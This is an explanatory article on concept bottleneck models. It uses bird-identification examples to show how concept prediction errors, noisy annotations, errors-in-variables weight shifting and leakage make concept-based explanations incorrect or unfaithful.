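# How errors in a perception module corrupt explanations built on its outputs

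## Explanations made of predicted concepts, and the two ways they can be wrong

A concept-based model is a machine learning system with two stages. The first stage turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into scores for named properties that a person could look for, such as "has a black wing" or "has a crest". The second stage computes the output from those scores. People build systems this way because the scores also serve as an explanation. A user who wonders why a photograph was labeled "scarlet tanager" can look up which properties scored high and how much each counted toward the label. Most of the research uses images, and common test cases are identifying birds and grading knee x-rays. Recent work applies the design to language models.

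An explanation of this kind can be wrong about the bird, for example by citing a black wing when the wing is red. It can also be wrong about the model. The wing may be black, but the score for "black wing" may have risen because of the leaves behind the bird, and would have risen without any wing in the picture. A model can have either fault without the other.

### A model in two parts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its standard form. Systems for face recognition and animal identification were already predicting attributes before labels in 2009, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to label soon beat them on accuracy. Koh and colleagues found a simple way to convert such a network, by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the human annotation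 for its concept.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form *f*(*g*(*x*)). The concept extractor *g* maps the input *x* to one score per concept, which can often be read as the probability that the concept is present. The inference layer *f* maps these scores to the label. The model is called a "bottleneck" because *f* has no other access to the input.

Take a toy model, with invented numbers, that tells apart the males of three red North American songbirds. The scarlet tanager has black wings, the summer tanager is red all over, and the northern cardinal has a crest. The extractor scores three concepts, and the inference layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. For one photograph the sum for "scarlet tanager" might look like this:

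| Concept | Score | Weight for "scarlet tanager" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| red belly | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| black wing | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| crest | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | | | 4.0 |

The weights for the summer tanager are 3, −2 and −2, which gives 0.9. Those for the cardinal are 2, −1 and 3, which gives 1.3. So the model outputs "scarlet tanager". The explanation is the last column of the table, which shows that this output comes mainly from the black wing, then from the red belly, and hardly at all from the crest.

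The weights alone give a more general explanation, which holds for every photograph. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a study of facial pain in sheep, uses its weights to show how much each facial sign on a clinical scale adds to each level of pain. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, likewise describe the size of a weight as the importance of its concept in a CBM. The method also scales to a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into such a model using a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and one can still compute exactly what each concept adds to the score of an output word.

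This bookkeeping relies on the inference layer being a weighted sum. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove that three common ways of assigning credit agree in that case: removing a concept, inserting it on its own, and multiplying its value by the slope of the output. The credits then add up to the output, apart from a constant. If the inference layer is nonlinear, the three methods can disagree. The x-ray model of Koh and colleagues has such a layer, a small three-layer network, so no single table of weights can explain its output.

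One can always change a score and recompute the label, which is called an intervention. Setting "black wing" to 0 in the toy model lowers the scarlet tanager's sum to 1.6 and raises the summer tanager's to 2.5 and the cardinal's to 2.1. The model would therefore have output "summer tanager" if the extractor had scored the wing as not black. A birder who sees that the extractor has misjudged a wing can intervene to correct the label. On the x-rays, where severity runs from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with a radiologist's values and cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

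An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the actual bird or knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might be an excellent sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score could then make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate, even though treating the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

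The extractor and the inference layer can learn separately or together, and Koh and colleagues compared three arrangements. In independent training, the extractor learns to match the annotators' concept values, while the inference layer learns to get from the annotators' values to the species. The two parts meet only afterwards. In sequential training, the extractor learns first, and the inference layer then learns from the extractor's scores, mistakes included. In joint training both learn at once, by minimising

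label error + λ × concept error,

where the number λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The choice of training method affects what a weight means. An independently trained inference layer gets its weight for "black wing" from wings that a person judged to be black, while a sequentially trained one gets it from whatever the extractor marks as a black wing. Under joint training, the label error also adjusts the extractor, and can push the "black wing" score towards anything that helps to separate the species. On the bird task, the joint model mislabelled 19.9% of the photographs, against 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. An ordinary network without concept training mislabelled 17.5%. The concept error hardly differed between the three CBMs, at 3.1 to 3.4%, so joint training appears to have improved species accuracy here with little loss of concept accuracy.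 On the x-rays, however, when Koh and colleagues made λ too small, the scores drifted so far from the concepts that replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly worse.

In the bird models, the extractor produces an unbounded number for each concept, the logit, which a squashing function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. The sequential and joint models pass the logit itself to the inference layer, which complicates interventions. The logit for "certainly present" would be infinite, so the experimenters substitute the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training set, and the 5th percentile for "absent". Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the need for this workaround to a gap in the design. A CBM defines how to get a concept value from an internal score, but not how to get the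 score from the value, because the score may also depend on other things in the photograph.

### The bird dataset, and what its concepts leave out

The bird figures come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds marked which of 312 visual attributes applied to each photograph, and the labels were inconsistent. One worker would mark a belly as red where another marked it as rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, and later work on CBMs mostly uses this version.

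The vote removes noise, but it also removes true details of individual photographs. Female scarlet tanagers are yellowish, but if most of the photographs show males, every female in the set is labeled red-bellied. A wing hidden behind a branch is still labeled black. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agree on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and on about 84% where the annotator was most certain. An extractor that reproduced what each annotator saw would therefore reach a concept accuracy of about 82% on the voted labels, whereas the extractors of Koh and colleagues reached about 97%. Part of the difference may come from annotators' mistakes, which the vote corrects. But an extractor cannot see a wing behind a branch, so to match the voted label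 it has to rely on what is typical of the species.

A list of concepts can also be too short for its task. Researchers measure what a list leaves out using mutual information, written I(A; B), the amount, usually in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half the birds in a collection are scarlet tanagers and half are summer tanagers, wing colour identifies the species and so carries one bit of information about it, while a coin toss carries none.

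A concept set is complete when it contains everything in the input that is relevant to the label. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the true concept values C are known, the photograph X adds almost no information about the label Y. With "red belly" as its only concept, the toy model could not separate its three species. Adding "black wing" and "crest" makes the set complete for typical males, but adding a fourth red species makes it incomplete again. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete sets are the normal case, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property that a task will need. For example, a model whose animal concepts omit "scales" will have trouble with reptiles, however good its other concepts are.

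Whether CUB's concept set is complete depends on which labels are taken as true. Under the voted labels, every species has its own fixed pattern of concepts, so the concepts identify the species perfectly, as in a lookup table. Using the original labels, Saralajew and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the annotators' concept values alone, and the best identified the species with 37.5% accuracy. Cleaner annotations would probably raise that figure, and Saralajew and colleagues treat it as a rough reference point rather than a ceiling. Widely used concept models, however, exceed 70% accuracy on the same dataset. One possible source of the extra accuracy is leakage, which is information in the concept scores that the true concept values do not contain.

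### Explaining a model that already exists

Post-hoc methods fit concepts to a finished model. Kůr and colleagues describe a well-known example from 2018, TCAV. The user collects pictures with and without some property, such as stripes, and fits a boundary between the two groups in the model's internal activations. The direction across the boundary represents the concept, and the user measures how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction, without changing the model.

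Koh and colleagues tried the simplest version of this on CUB, fitting a linear probe for each concept to an ordinary bird classifier. The probes got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the CBMs. Even a perfect probe would show only that "black wing" can be recovered from the activations, not that the classifier uses it.

Cynthia Rudin made a more general objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). An explanation that matched a black box completely would be equal to the black box and could replace it, so any other explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. Her example is software that predicts arrests without using race. Because criminal history and age correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule that refers only to race, but that rule would misdescribe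 how the software computes them. Rudin recommends using models whose own workings a person can read, and CBMs are one attempt at that.

Post-hoc CBMs belong partly to both groups. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) describes a method in which the developer freezes a trained network, learns a projection from its activations to concept scores, and trains a new classifier on the scores. That classifier computes its label from concepts, but the frozen network learned its features before anyone specified concepts such as "black wing".

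Concept-based models also differ in where their concepts come from. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, distinguish between models that learn concepts from human labels and models that find concepts on their own while learning the task. Concepts found this way have no names until a person examines and names them.

### Correct explanations and faithful ones

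A concept-based explanation is correct if its claims about concepts are true of the input, for example if a bird described as having a red belly and a black wing has both. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness in much the same way and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Anyone with a field guide can check correctness by looking at the photograph, but they can't judge faithfulness that way.

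Suppose the toy model outputs "scarlet tanager" and the explanation cites a black wing. In the ordinary case, the picture shows a male scarlet tanager in plain view, its black wing raised the label's score, and the explanation is both correct and faithful. If the picture instead shows a summer tanager in deep shade, its red wing looks nearly black, so the extractor scores "black wing" at 0.8 and the model mislabels the bird. The explanation is then incorrect, because the bird has no black wing, but still faithful, because the misjudged wing produced the label. It is also useful, because the user can see from it where the error lies and which score to change.

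A different model's "black wing" score might respond to oak leaves because most of the scarlet tanagers in its training photographs sat in oaks. Given another scarlet tanager in an oak, the model produces an explanation that is correct but unfaithful. The wing is black and the label is right, but nothing on the screen shows that the score came from the leaves. Rudin's arrest rule can likewise be true of the person but false of the software. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model, and suggest that this may be the worst case. If the oak-leaf model is given a summer tanager in an oak, its explanation is both incorrect and unfaithful, because the bird has no black wing and the label didn't depend on any wing.

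Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers provided by humans, because a model's wrong predictions need explaining as much as its right ones. If they are right, concept accuracy measures correctness and cannot be used to measure faithfulness. For example, the oak-leaf model would have excellent concept accuracy on "black wing" as long as tanagers and oaks appeared together in the test photographs.

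The literature does not consistently distinguish faithfulness from correctness. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful when it has the lowest expected error against the true concepts, which is closer to correctness, and they note that studies of leakage use the term differently. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts both inaccurate detection and unintended extra information as failures of faithfulness. When Nguyen and colleagues discuss a method that extracts the concept "vehicle" from a picture of a cat, they call the explanation incorrect, which seems the better word.

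### The argument that a bottleneck guarantees faithfulness

Advocates of built-in interpretability often treat faithfulness as a consequence of the design. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) write in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that inherently interpretable models naturally provide faithful explanations because these models reveal their own decision logic. The sheep study applies this reasoning to a bottleneck: the animal's appearance can affect the predicted pain only through the concepts, which are therefore "causally necessary by construction". For a CBM, the argument needs three premises.

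1. The bottleneck premise: the model computes the label from the concept scores and from nothing else.
2. The reporting premise: the explanation reports those scores, and how the inference layer used them.
3. The meaning premise: each score measures the property in its name.

If all three assumptions hold, "the black wing added 2.4" accurately describes how the model arrived at "scarlet tanager", in words a birder understands.

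In the original CBM, the architecture guarantees the bottleneck premise, which can be confirmed by inspecting the wiring. Many successors relax it. Some add a side channel that carries unnamed features from the input to the inference layer, usually because the concept set is incomplete. Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector. The user sees one score per concept, but the inference layer uses the vectors. The language model of Madsen and colleagues includes a channel for unknown concepts and a residual alongside the named concepts. Its contributions still add up exactly, but part of the sum has no informative name.

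Reporting is also possible, provided that the explanation includes every score at full precision. An explanation that lists only the top five of 112 concepts, or turns each score into "present" or "absent", omits numbers used to compute the label. Even rounding can matter when the inference layer takes logits as input, because probabilities as close as 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 6.9.

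Nothing in the architecture guarantees the meaning premise. If the unit were renamed from "black wing" to "yellow foot", the wiring would be the same, the sum would still come to 4.0 and the report would still be complete, but the explanation would be nonsense. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran essentially this experiment. They replaced the learned concept projections with random ones, which have no meaning, and classifiers trained on the random scores could still reach competitive accuracy. The design guarantees only that a certain unit put out 0.8 and that this added 2.4 to a sum, which is much less than a birder reads off the table.

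Only training links a score to the concept it is named after. The concept penalty trains a unit to agree with the annotations, but Almudévar and colleagues point out that a unit from which one can recover "black wing" may also hold any amount of other information. In the worst case, it could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the training objective. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes CBMs as interpretable by design but acknowledges that a concept layer does not guarantee representations of only the intended concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned in a footnote that a model can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations when the validation data share them. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs verifying. Attention weights, which set how much each word of a text counts inside a language model,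 were once considered inherently interpretable, but later tests cast doubt on this.

The known kinds of error undermine different parts of this argument. Information that travels through a side channel breaks the bottleneck premise, and a shortened list of concepts breaks the reporting premise. The other errors affect what the scores mean. A plain misclassification, like the wing in the shade, is the least damaging, because the score does respond to wing colour and is wrong for one bird. The explanation is then incorrect but can still be faithful. With leakage inside the scores, a score no longer measures only its own concept. In a reasoning shortcut, where the labels are right although the concepts do not match their names, the score measures something else, such as oak leaves. Sometimes the concept labels come from another dataset or from a vision-language model, which is trained on images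 and text and can be asked whether a described property is present. The meaning of "black wing" then depends on which wings are labelled black in that source, and an extractor can reproduce those labels perfectly and still be wrong about the bird.

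## Wrong concept values, and how they shift credit between concepts

In the toy model's example, the photograph of a scarlet tanager scored 0.9 for a red belly, 0.8 for a black wing and 0.1 for a crest. If the extractor wrongly outputs 0.1 for the belly, the sums become 2.4 for the scarlet tanager, −1.5 for the summer tanager and −0.3 for the cardinal. The label is still right, but the explanation now describes a bird without a red belly. If instead a leaf behind the bird's head raises the crest score to 0.9, the sums become 2.4, −0.7 and 3.7. The explanation is false again, and the model also outputs the wrong label, "northern cardinal".

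When a concept's score changes, the gap between two labels changes by that amount times the difference between their weights for the concept. A crest has a weight of 3 for the cardinal and −2 for the scarlet tanager, so raising its score by 0.8 shifts the gap by 4.0, enough for the cardinal to overtake the tanager, which was 2.7 ahead. A red belly has a weight of 2 for both species, so an error about the belly can't change the gap between them. A user who checks only the labels would catch the error about the crest but miss the one about the belly.

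### How errors add up over 112 concepts

A CBM is usually right about any single concept. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one on CUB that got 96.5% of concept values right, about the same as the models of Koh and colleagues. But each photograph has 112 concepts, so on average about four of them are wrong (112 × 0.035). If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 112 right would be about 2% (0.965^112). The same model named the species correctly in 74.3% of photographs, so nearly all of its correct labels would then come with at least one false concept. An explanation that listed only five concepts would be entirely true about 84% of the time, provided that those five were no harder to predict than the rest.

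Real errors are not independent, and on CUB they cluster for several reasons. If the bird is small, dark or half hidden, many concepts become hard to score at once. Some concepts also exclude each other, so an extractor that scores a black wing as brown makes two errors, one for each colour. Since the majority vote gave each species a single set of concept values, a bird that looks like a member of another species can also get wrong scores on every concept that separates the two.

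Clustering leaves the average at four errors per photograph but changes how they are spread. If all the errors fell in the 25.7% of photographs that the model mislabels, those photographs would average about 15 wrong concepts each, and every correctly labelled bird would have a correct explanation. Actual models probably fall between this case and the one where errors are independent. A concept accuracy of 96.5% therefore isn't enough to work out how many explanations are free of errors.

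On another dataset, AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), some of the concept errors must be in photographs that the model classified correctly. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes as concepts. Park and colleagues' extractor got only 78.5% of the attributes right, or about 18 errors per photograph, yet the model named the animal correctly 86.5% of the time. Even if every concept were wrong in every misclassified photograph, the correctly classified ones would still average nearly eight errors each. The model can still name the animal because 85 attributes are far more than it needs to tell 50 animals apart. However, some of these errors may come from the annotations. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that AwA2's photographs, like CUB's, may not match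 their concept labels.

### How an error in one concept gives credit to another

So far, only the scores have been wrong. But the inference layer learns its weights from data, and errors in that data's concept values can make the weights wrong for every photograph. Statisticians call this problem errors in variables and have known about it since at least the 1930s.

With a single input, noise makes the input a poorer guide to the outcome, so least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error, gives it a weight closer to zero. With two correlated inputs, some of the credit that a noisy input loses can go to the other. Measurement error can therefore also strengthen an apparent effect, though many people believe it can only weaken one. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists this belief among its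 misperceptions.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and a regression that includes the temperature gives ice cream no credit for the deaths. They simulated 120 summer days and replaced the temperature with rough ratings of how hot it felt. Ice cream sales then appeared to predict deaths, over and above the heat, in 92% of 10,000 runs. The ratings capture only part of the heat, and ice cream sales supply some of the missing information about it.

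The same thing can happen with the color of a bird's wing. Let *X*₁ be how black the wing is and *X*₂ how black the tail is, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Birds with black wings tend to have black tails, so *X*₁ and *X*₂ have a correlation of 0.6. The numeric label *Y* equals *X*₁, so the right weights are 1 for the wing and 0 for the tail. The model receives the exact value of *X*₂, but branches often hide the wing, so in place of *X*₁ it receives *W*₁ = *X*₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else.

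Least squares finds the two weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂, by solving two equations:

Var(*W*₁) × *b*₁ + Cov(*W*₁, *X*₂) × *b*₂ = Cov(*W*₁, *Y*)

Cov(*W*₁, *X*₂) × *b*₁ + Var(*X*₂) × *b*₂ = Cov(*X*₂, *Y*)

The noise raises the variance of the wing measurement from 1 to 2 and leaves all the covariances unchanged. With the numbers filled in, the equations are

2*b*₁ + 0.6*b*₂ = 1

0.6*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 0.6

From the lower equation, *b*₂ = 0.6 − 0.6*b*₁. Substituting this into the upper equation gives 1.64*b*₁ = 0.64, so *b*₁ is about 0.39 and *b*₂ about 0.37. The tail has no effect on the label, but it gets almost as much credit as the wing.

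Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, gives the formula for any number of inputs. With unlimited data, the learned weights are

*b* = (*V* + Σ)⁻¹ *V* β,

where β holds the true weights, *V* the variances and covariances of the true inputs, and Σ the variances of the noise. Abel calls the movement of credit "weight shifting". The table applies the formula to the wing and the tail with different amounts of noise.

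| Noise variance, wing | Noise variance, tail | Weight of wing | Weight of tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Credit shifts towards the concepts that the model measures well. If the wing measurement is noisy enough, the tail gets almost four times its weight. Equal noise in both measurements reduces the shift.

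Abel shows that credit can also reach a concept that is uncorrelated with the one that matters, when both are correlated with a third. If we add a perfectly measured concept to the example that is uncorrelated with the wing but has a correlation of 0.6 with the tail, the weights become 0.30 for the wing, 0.65 for the tail and −0.39 for the new concept, although the last two should be zero. A list of 112 concepts contains many that are linked in this way.

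Errors can also reverse the sign of a weight. In *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, Brunner and Austin (2009) simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, where half the variance of one was measurement noise. An input with a true weight of −0.5 ended up with a weight of about +0.24. An explanation built on such weights would cite a concept as evidence for a label when it is evidence against it.

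Concepts are usually either present or absent, though, so an error can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse. Unlike added noise, such an error depends on the true value. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), which deals with misclassified categories, notes that the classical assumptions need not hold there. The exact numbers above therefore don't carry over to CUB, but the misplaced credit does. Brunner and Austin simulated two binary properties that agree 80% of the time, with an outcome that depends on only one of them. They recorded the relevant property wrongly in 40% of cases and the irrelevant one in 10%. With 250 cases per run, the standard test reported an effect of the irrelevant property in 983 of 1,000 runs. They got a similar result, 957 of 1,000, for noisy inputs to logistic regression, the kind of inference layer that Koh and colleagues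 used for birds.

More data does not help. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings become more common as the sample grows, because the estimate converges on the wrong value. Researchers who know how large the noise is can undo the shift by inverting Abel's formula. But Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, observe that most researchers make no correction, partly because they often lack the information for it. Brunner and Austin recommend measuring every input twice, which is not possible with CUB because it has only one annotator per photograph.

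The shifted weights predict better than the true ones when the measurements are noisy. In the two-concept example, they give an average squared error of 0.39, whereas the true weights of 1 and 0, applied to the noisy wing measurement, would give 1.0. An explanation that credits the tail therefore faithfully describes a model that makes sensible use of poor measurements. It misleads only a reader who takes the weights to show which properties determine the species. If someone supplies the true blackness of the wing, however, the error with the shifted weights falls only to 0.24, whereas with the true weights it would fall to zero.

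The training method determines which errors affect the weights. With independent training, only the annotators' mistakes shift credit. With sequential training, the extractor's mistakes also shift it, and a concept the extractor detects badly loses credit to correlated concepts it detects well. Koh and colleagues describe this as letting the inference layer adapt to how well the extractor can predict each concept. This helps accuracy, but a small weight may then mean only that the concept is hard to detect.

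### Random mistakes in the training labels

Penaloza and colleagues mention tired annotators, subjective judgements and image cropping as causes of wrong concept labels. Developers usually crop training images at random, and a crop can cut the wing out of an image that is still labelled "black wing", which no annotator can prevent.

Park and colleagues measured how such mistakes affect a CBM by flipping each concept label with a fixed probability before training. Their main experiments used independent training and a single linear inference layer. The table shows the results for three noise levels. Task accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model predicts the right species or animal. The concept alignment score measures how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts.

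| | CUB, no flips | CUB, 20% | CUB, 40% | AwA2, no flips | AwA2, 20% | AwA2, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy (%) | 96.5 | 91.6 | 85.4 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 75.3 |
| Task accuracy (%) | 74.3 | 50.4 | 4.0 | 86.5 | 82.3 | 41.9 |
| Concept alignment (%) | 84.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 68.5 |

On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels cut task accuracy by 16.6 points. At 40%, concept accuracy was still 85.4%, but that means about 16 wrong concepts per photograph instead of four, and the model almost never named the right bird. Park and colleagues also randomly changed the species labels, and found that wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as both kinds of error together.

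AwA2 was less affected, probably because it has about 750 photographs per animal, while CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. Random flips partly cancel out over many examples. Even with 40% of labels flipped, most labels for a given concept are still right, so an extractor with enough photographs could in principle learn the concept correctly. Mistakes that always go the same way, as in another model's labels, do not cancel out.

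Although every label had the same chance of being flipped, accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average across all 112 concepts, and about 23% did. At 40% noise, the extractor's accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when the experimenters repeated the flips with different random seeds, so chance can't explain the difference.

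An accuracy of 39.6% on a yes-or-no question is worse than chance, so the extractor must favour the wrong answer. Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and note that flipped labels obscure rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of photographs and 40% of its labels are flipped, 41% of photographs end up labelled "present", and only about one in fourteen of those labels is true. An extractor that can't learn the concept from such data may do best by scoring it as absent everywhere. It would then be right about nearly all the features that a species lacks and wrong about many that it has. This would fit the figures, since Park and colleagues examined the drops species by species.

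It would also help explain their most worrying result, that for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible. If 23% of concepts are susceptible, five picked at random would all be susceptible about once in 2,000 tries. The concepts that identify a species are often features that most other species lack, and flips affect rare features most. An explanation that lists only the most important concepts would therefore select the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

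The weights changed too. Park and colleagues tracked the five most influential concepts for Le Conte's sparrow, which included "white upperparts" and "grey back". At 20% noise, their order stayed largely the same. At 40%, "grey back" had very little weight left, irrelevant concepts had gained large weights, and "orange upper tail" counted against the species. The weights for Brewer's blackbird changed in a similar way.

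This is expected from errors in variables, because the inference layer in independent training learns from the flipped labels. Least squares divides credit between two correlated concepts based on how often they occur together, and flipped labels obscure that. For concepts that are present half the time, flipping 40% of the labels shrinks the correlation between two of them to a twenty-fifth of its true size. If the wing and tail were recorded only as present or absent, and both were flipped at that rate, the irrelevant tail would get 58% as much weight as the wing.

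### Which errors a correction can repair

A wrong concept score at test time affects only one photograph and doesn't change the model's weights, so replacing the score with the true value fixes the error. In the CUB model that Park and colleagues trained on clean labels, replacing every predicted concept with its true value raised task accuracy to 99.8%. Noise in the training labels also corrupts the inference layer's weights, so the layer computes a wrongly weighted sum even from true concept values. After full correction, the models trained with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped reached 98.4%, 95.7% and 89.4%. The model trained with 40% flipped reached only 53.1%, which is less than the clean model achieves without correction. Repairing such a model would require retraining its inference layer on better labels.

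At moderate noise, correcting a few well-chosen concepts can raise task accuracy substantially. Because a concept's true susceptibility is unknown without a clean model for comparison, Park and colleagues ranked concepts by how uncertain the extractor's predictions were, treating scores near 0.5 as the most uncertain. In the model trained on 20% noise, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five at random raised it to 56.2%. At 40% noise, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it only from 4.0% to 10.7%. Wrong corrections also did more harm in models trained on noisy labels than in those trained on clean labels.

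Park and colleagues tried to limit the damage during training with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method looks for parameters where the error stays low even after a small shift in the worst direction, whereas ordinary training looks only for low error. Each step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the error fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The idea is that parameters that tolerate small shifts depend less on fitting individual bad labels.

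On CUB, the method recovered little of the accuracy lost to noise. Task accuracy rose from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It rose more with clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so much of the benefit seems to be a general improvement in training. On AwA2 at 20% noise, the method recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.7%. The gains in concept accuracy came mainly from the susceptible concepts, which improved by about four points on CUB at both noise levels.

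Penaloza and colleagues changed the training penalty instead. Their method samples a set of concept values from the model's predictions and moves the model towards the labels only if the sample differs from them. This makes the updates smaller on average than those of the usual penalty. The method assumes only that the labels are better than the model's guess, not that they are correct. They report that it beat the usual penalty on three datasets, with and without added noise.

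Park and colleagues saw the same collapse with two other image networks, both of which had less than 2% task accuracy on CUB at 40% noise. Accuracy fell in much the same way when they confined the flips to groups of related concepts, such as the wing colours. Replacing the linear inference layer with a two-layer network made the model slightly worse.

The training method made a much larger difference. With 30% of CUB's labels flipped, the sequential model classified 47.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 23.3% for the independent model. The sequential model's inference layer may have adapted to the extractor's mistakes, which would explain the gap. With 40% flipped, both models fell to about 5%, but the jointly trained model still classified 50.1% correctly.

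Its measured concept accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. That figure may exaggerate the damage, since an extractor as good as the clean joint model would score about 58% against labels with 40% flipped. Either way, the model could still tell the species apart even though the concept labels it learned from were only slightly better than random. Because joint training also fits the extractor to the species labels, the concept scores can carry information about the species that was not in the concept labels.

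## Leakage: concept scores that carry more than the concept

Concept scores can carry extra information about the label even when every concept prediction is right. Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of scarlet tanagers and summer tanagers, and a model has to tell them apart with a single concept, "perched on a branch". Half the birds of each species are perched, so the concept is useless for the task. The extractor produces these scores:

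| | Scarlet tanager | Summer tanager |
|---|---|---|
| Perched | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Not perched | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%, because 0.9 and 0.8 both count as "present" and 0.2 and 0.1 as "absent". But each of the four scores occurs with only one species, so the score carries one bit of information about the species, enough to tell the two apart, even though the true concept value carries none.

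A layer that only multiplies this score by a weight can't make full use of the bit, because the species alternate as the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With any cut-off, it classifies at most 75% of the birds correctly. A small neural network can learn the four values and classify them all correctly. For a perched scarlet tanager, the explanation would then be that the bird is perched, with a score of 0.9, which is correct but isn't why the model chose the species.

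A weighted sum of just two concept scores can be enough to exploit leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, but the extractor might score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs. If fur and tail get 0.9 and 0.8 for a cat, and 0.8 and 0.9 for a dog, weights of 50 and −50 give a sum of 5 for the cat and −5 for the dog. In the table of weights, fur would then appear as strong evidence for a cat and a tail as strong evidence against one.

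### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Task leakage is the information that the scores add about the label for someone who already knows the true concept values. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write it as

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Here Y is the label, C the true concept values and Ĉ the scores. H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains after learning the quantities after the bar. In the tanager example, knowing whether a bird is perched leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species, and knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

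Inter-concept leakage is defined the same way, with another concept in place of the label. It is I(C₂; Ĉ₁ | C₁), the information that the score for one concept adds about a second concept, beyond what the true value of the first gives. If birds with black wings tend to have black tails, a black wing is already evidence of a black tail, and that evidence does not count as leakage. But if the extractor gives a black wing 0.9 when the tail is also black and 0.8 when the tail is red, the wing score leaks the colour of the tail, and the weight for the wing can include credit that belongs to the tail. This can happen even when every thresholded concept is right, whereas in errors-in-variables problems credit is misassigned because the measurements are wrong.

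### Where the extra information comes from

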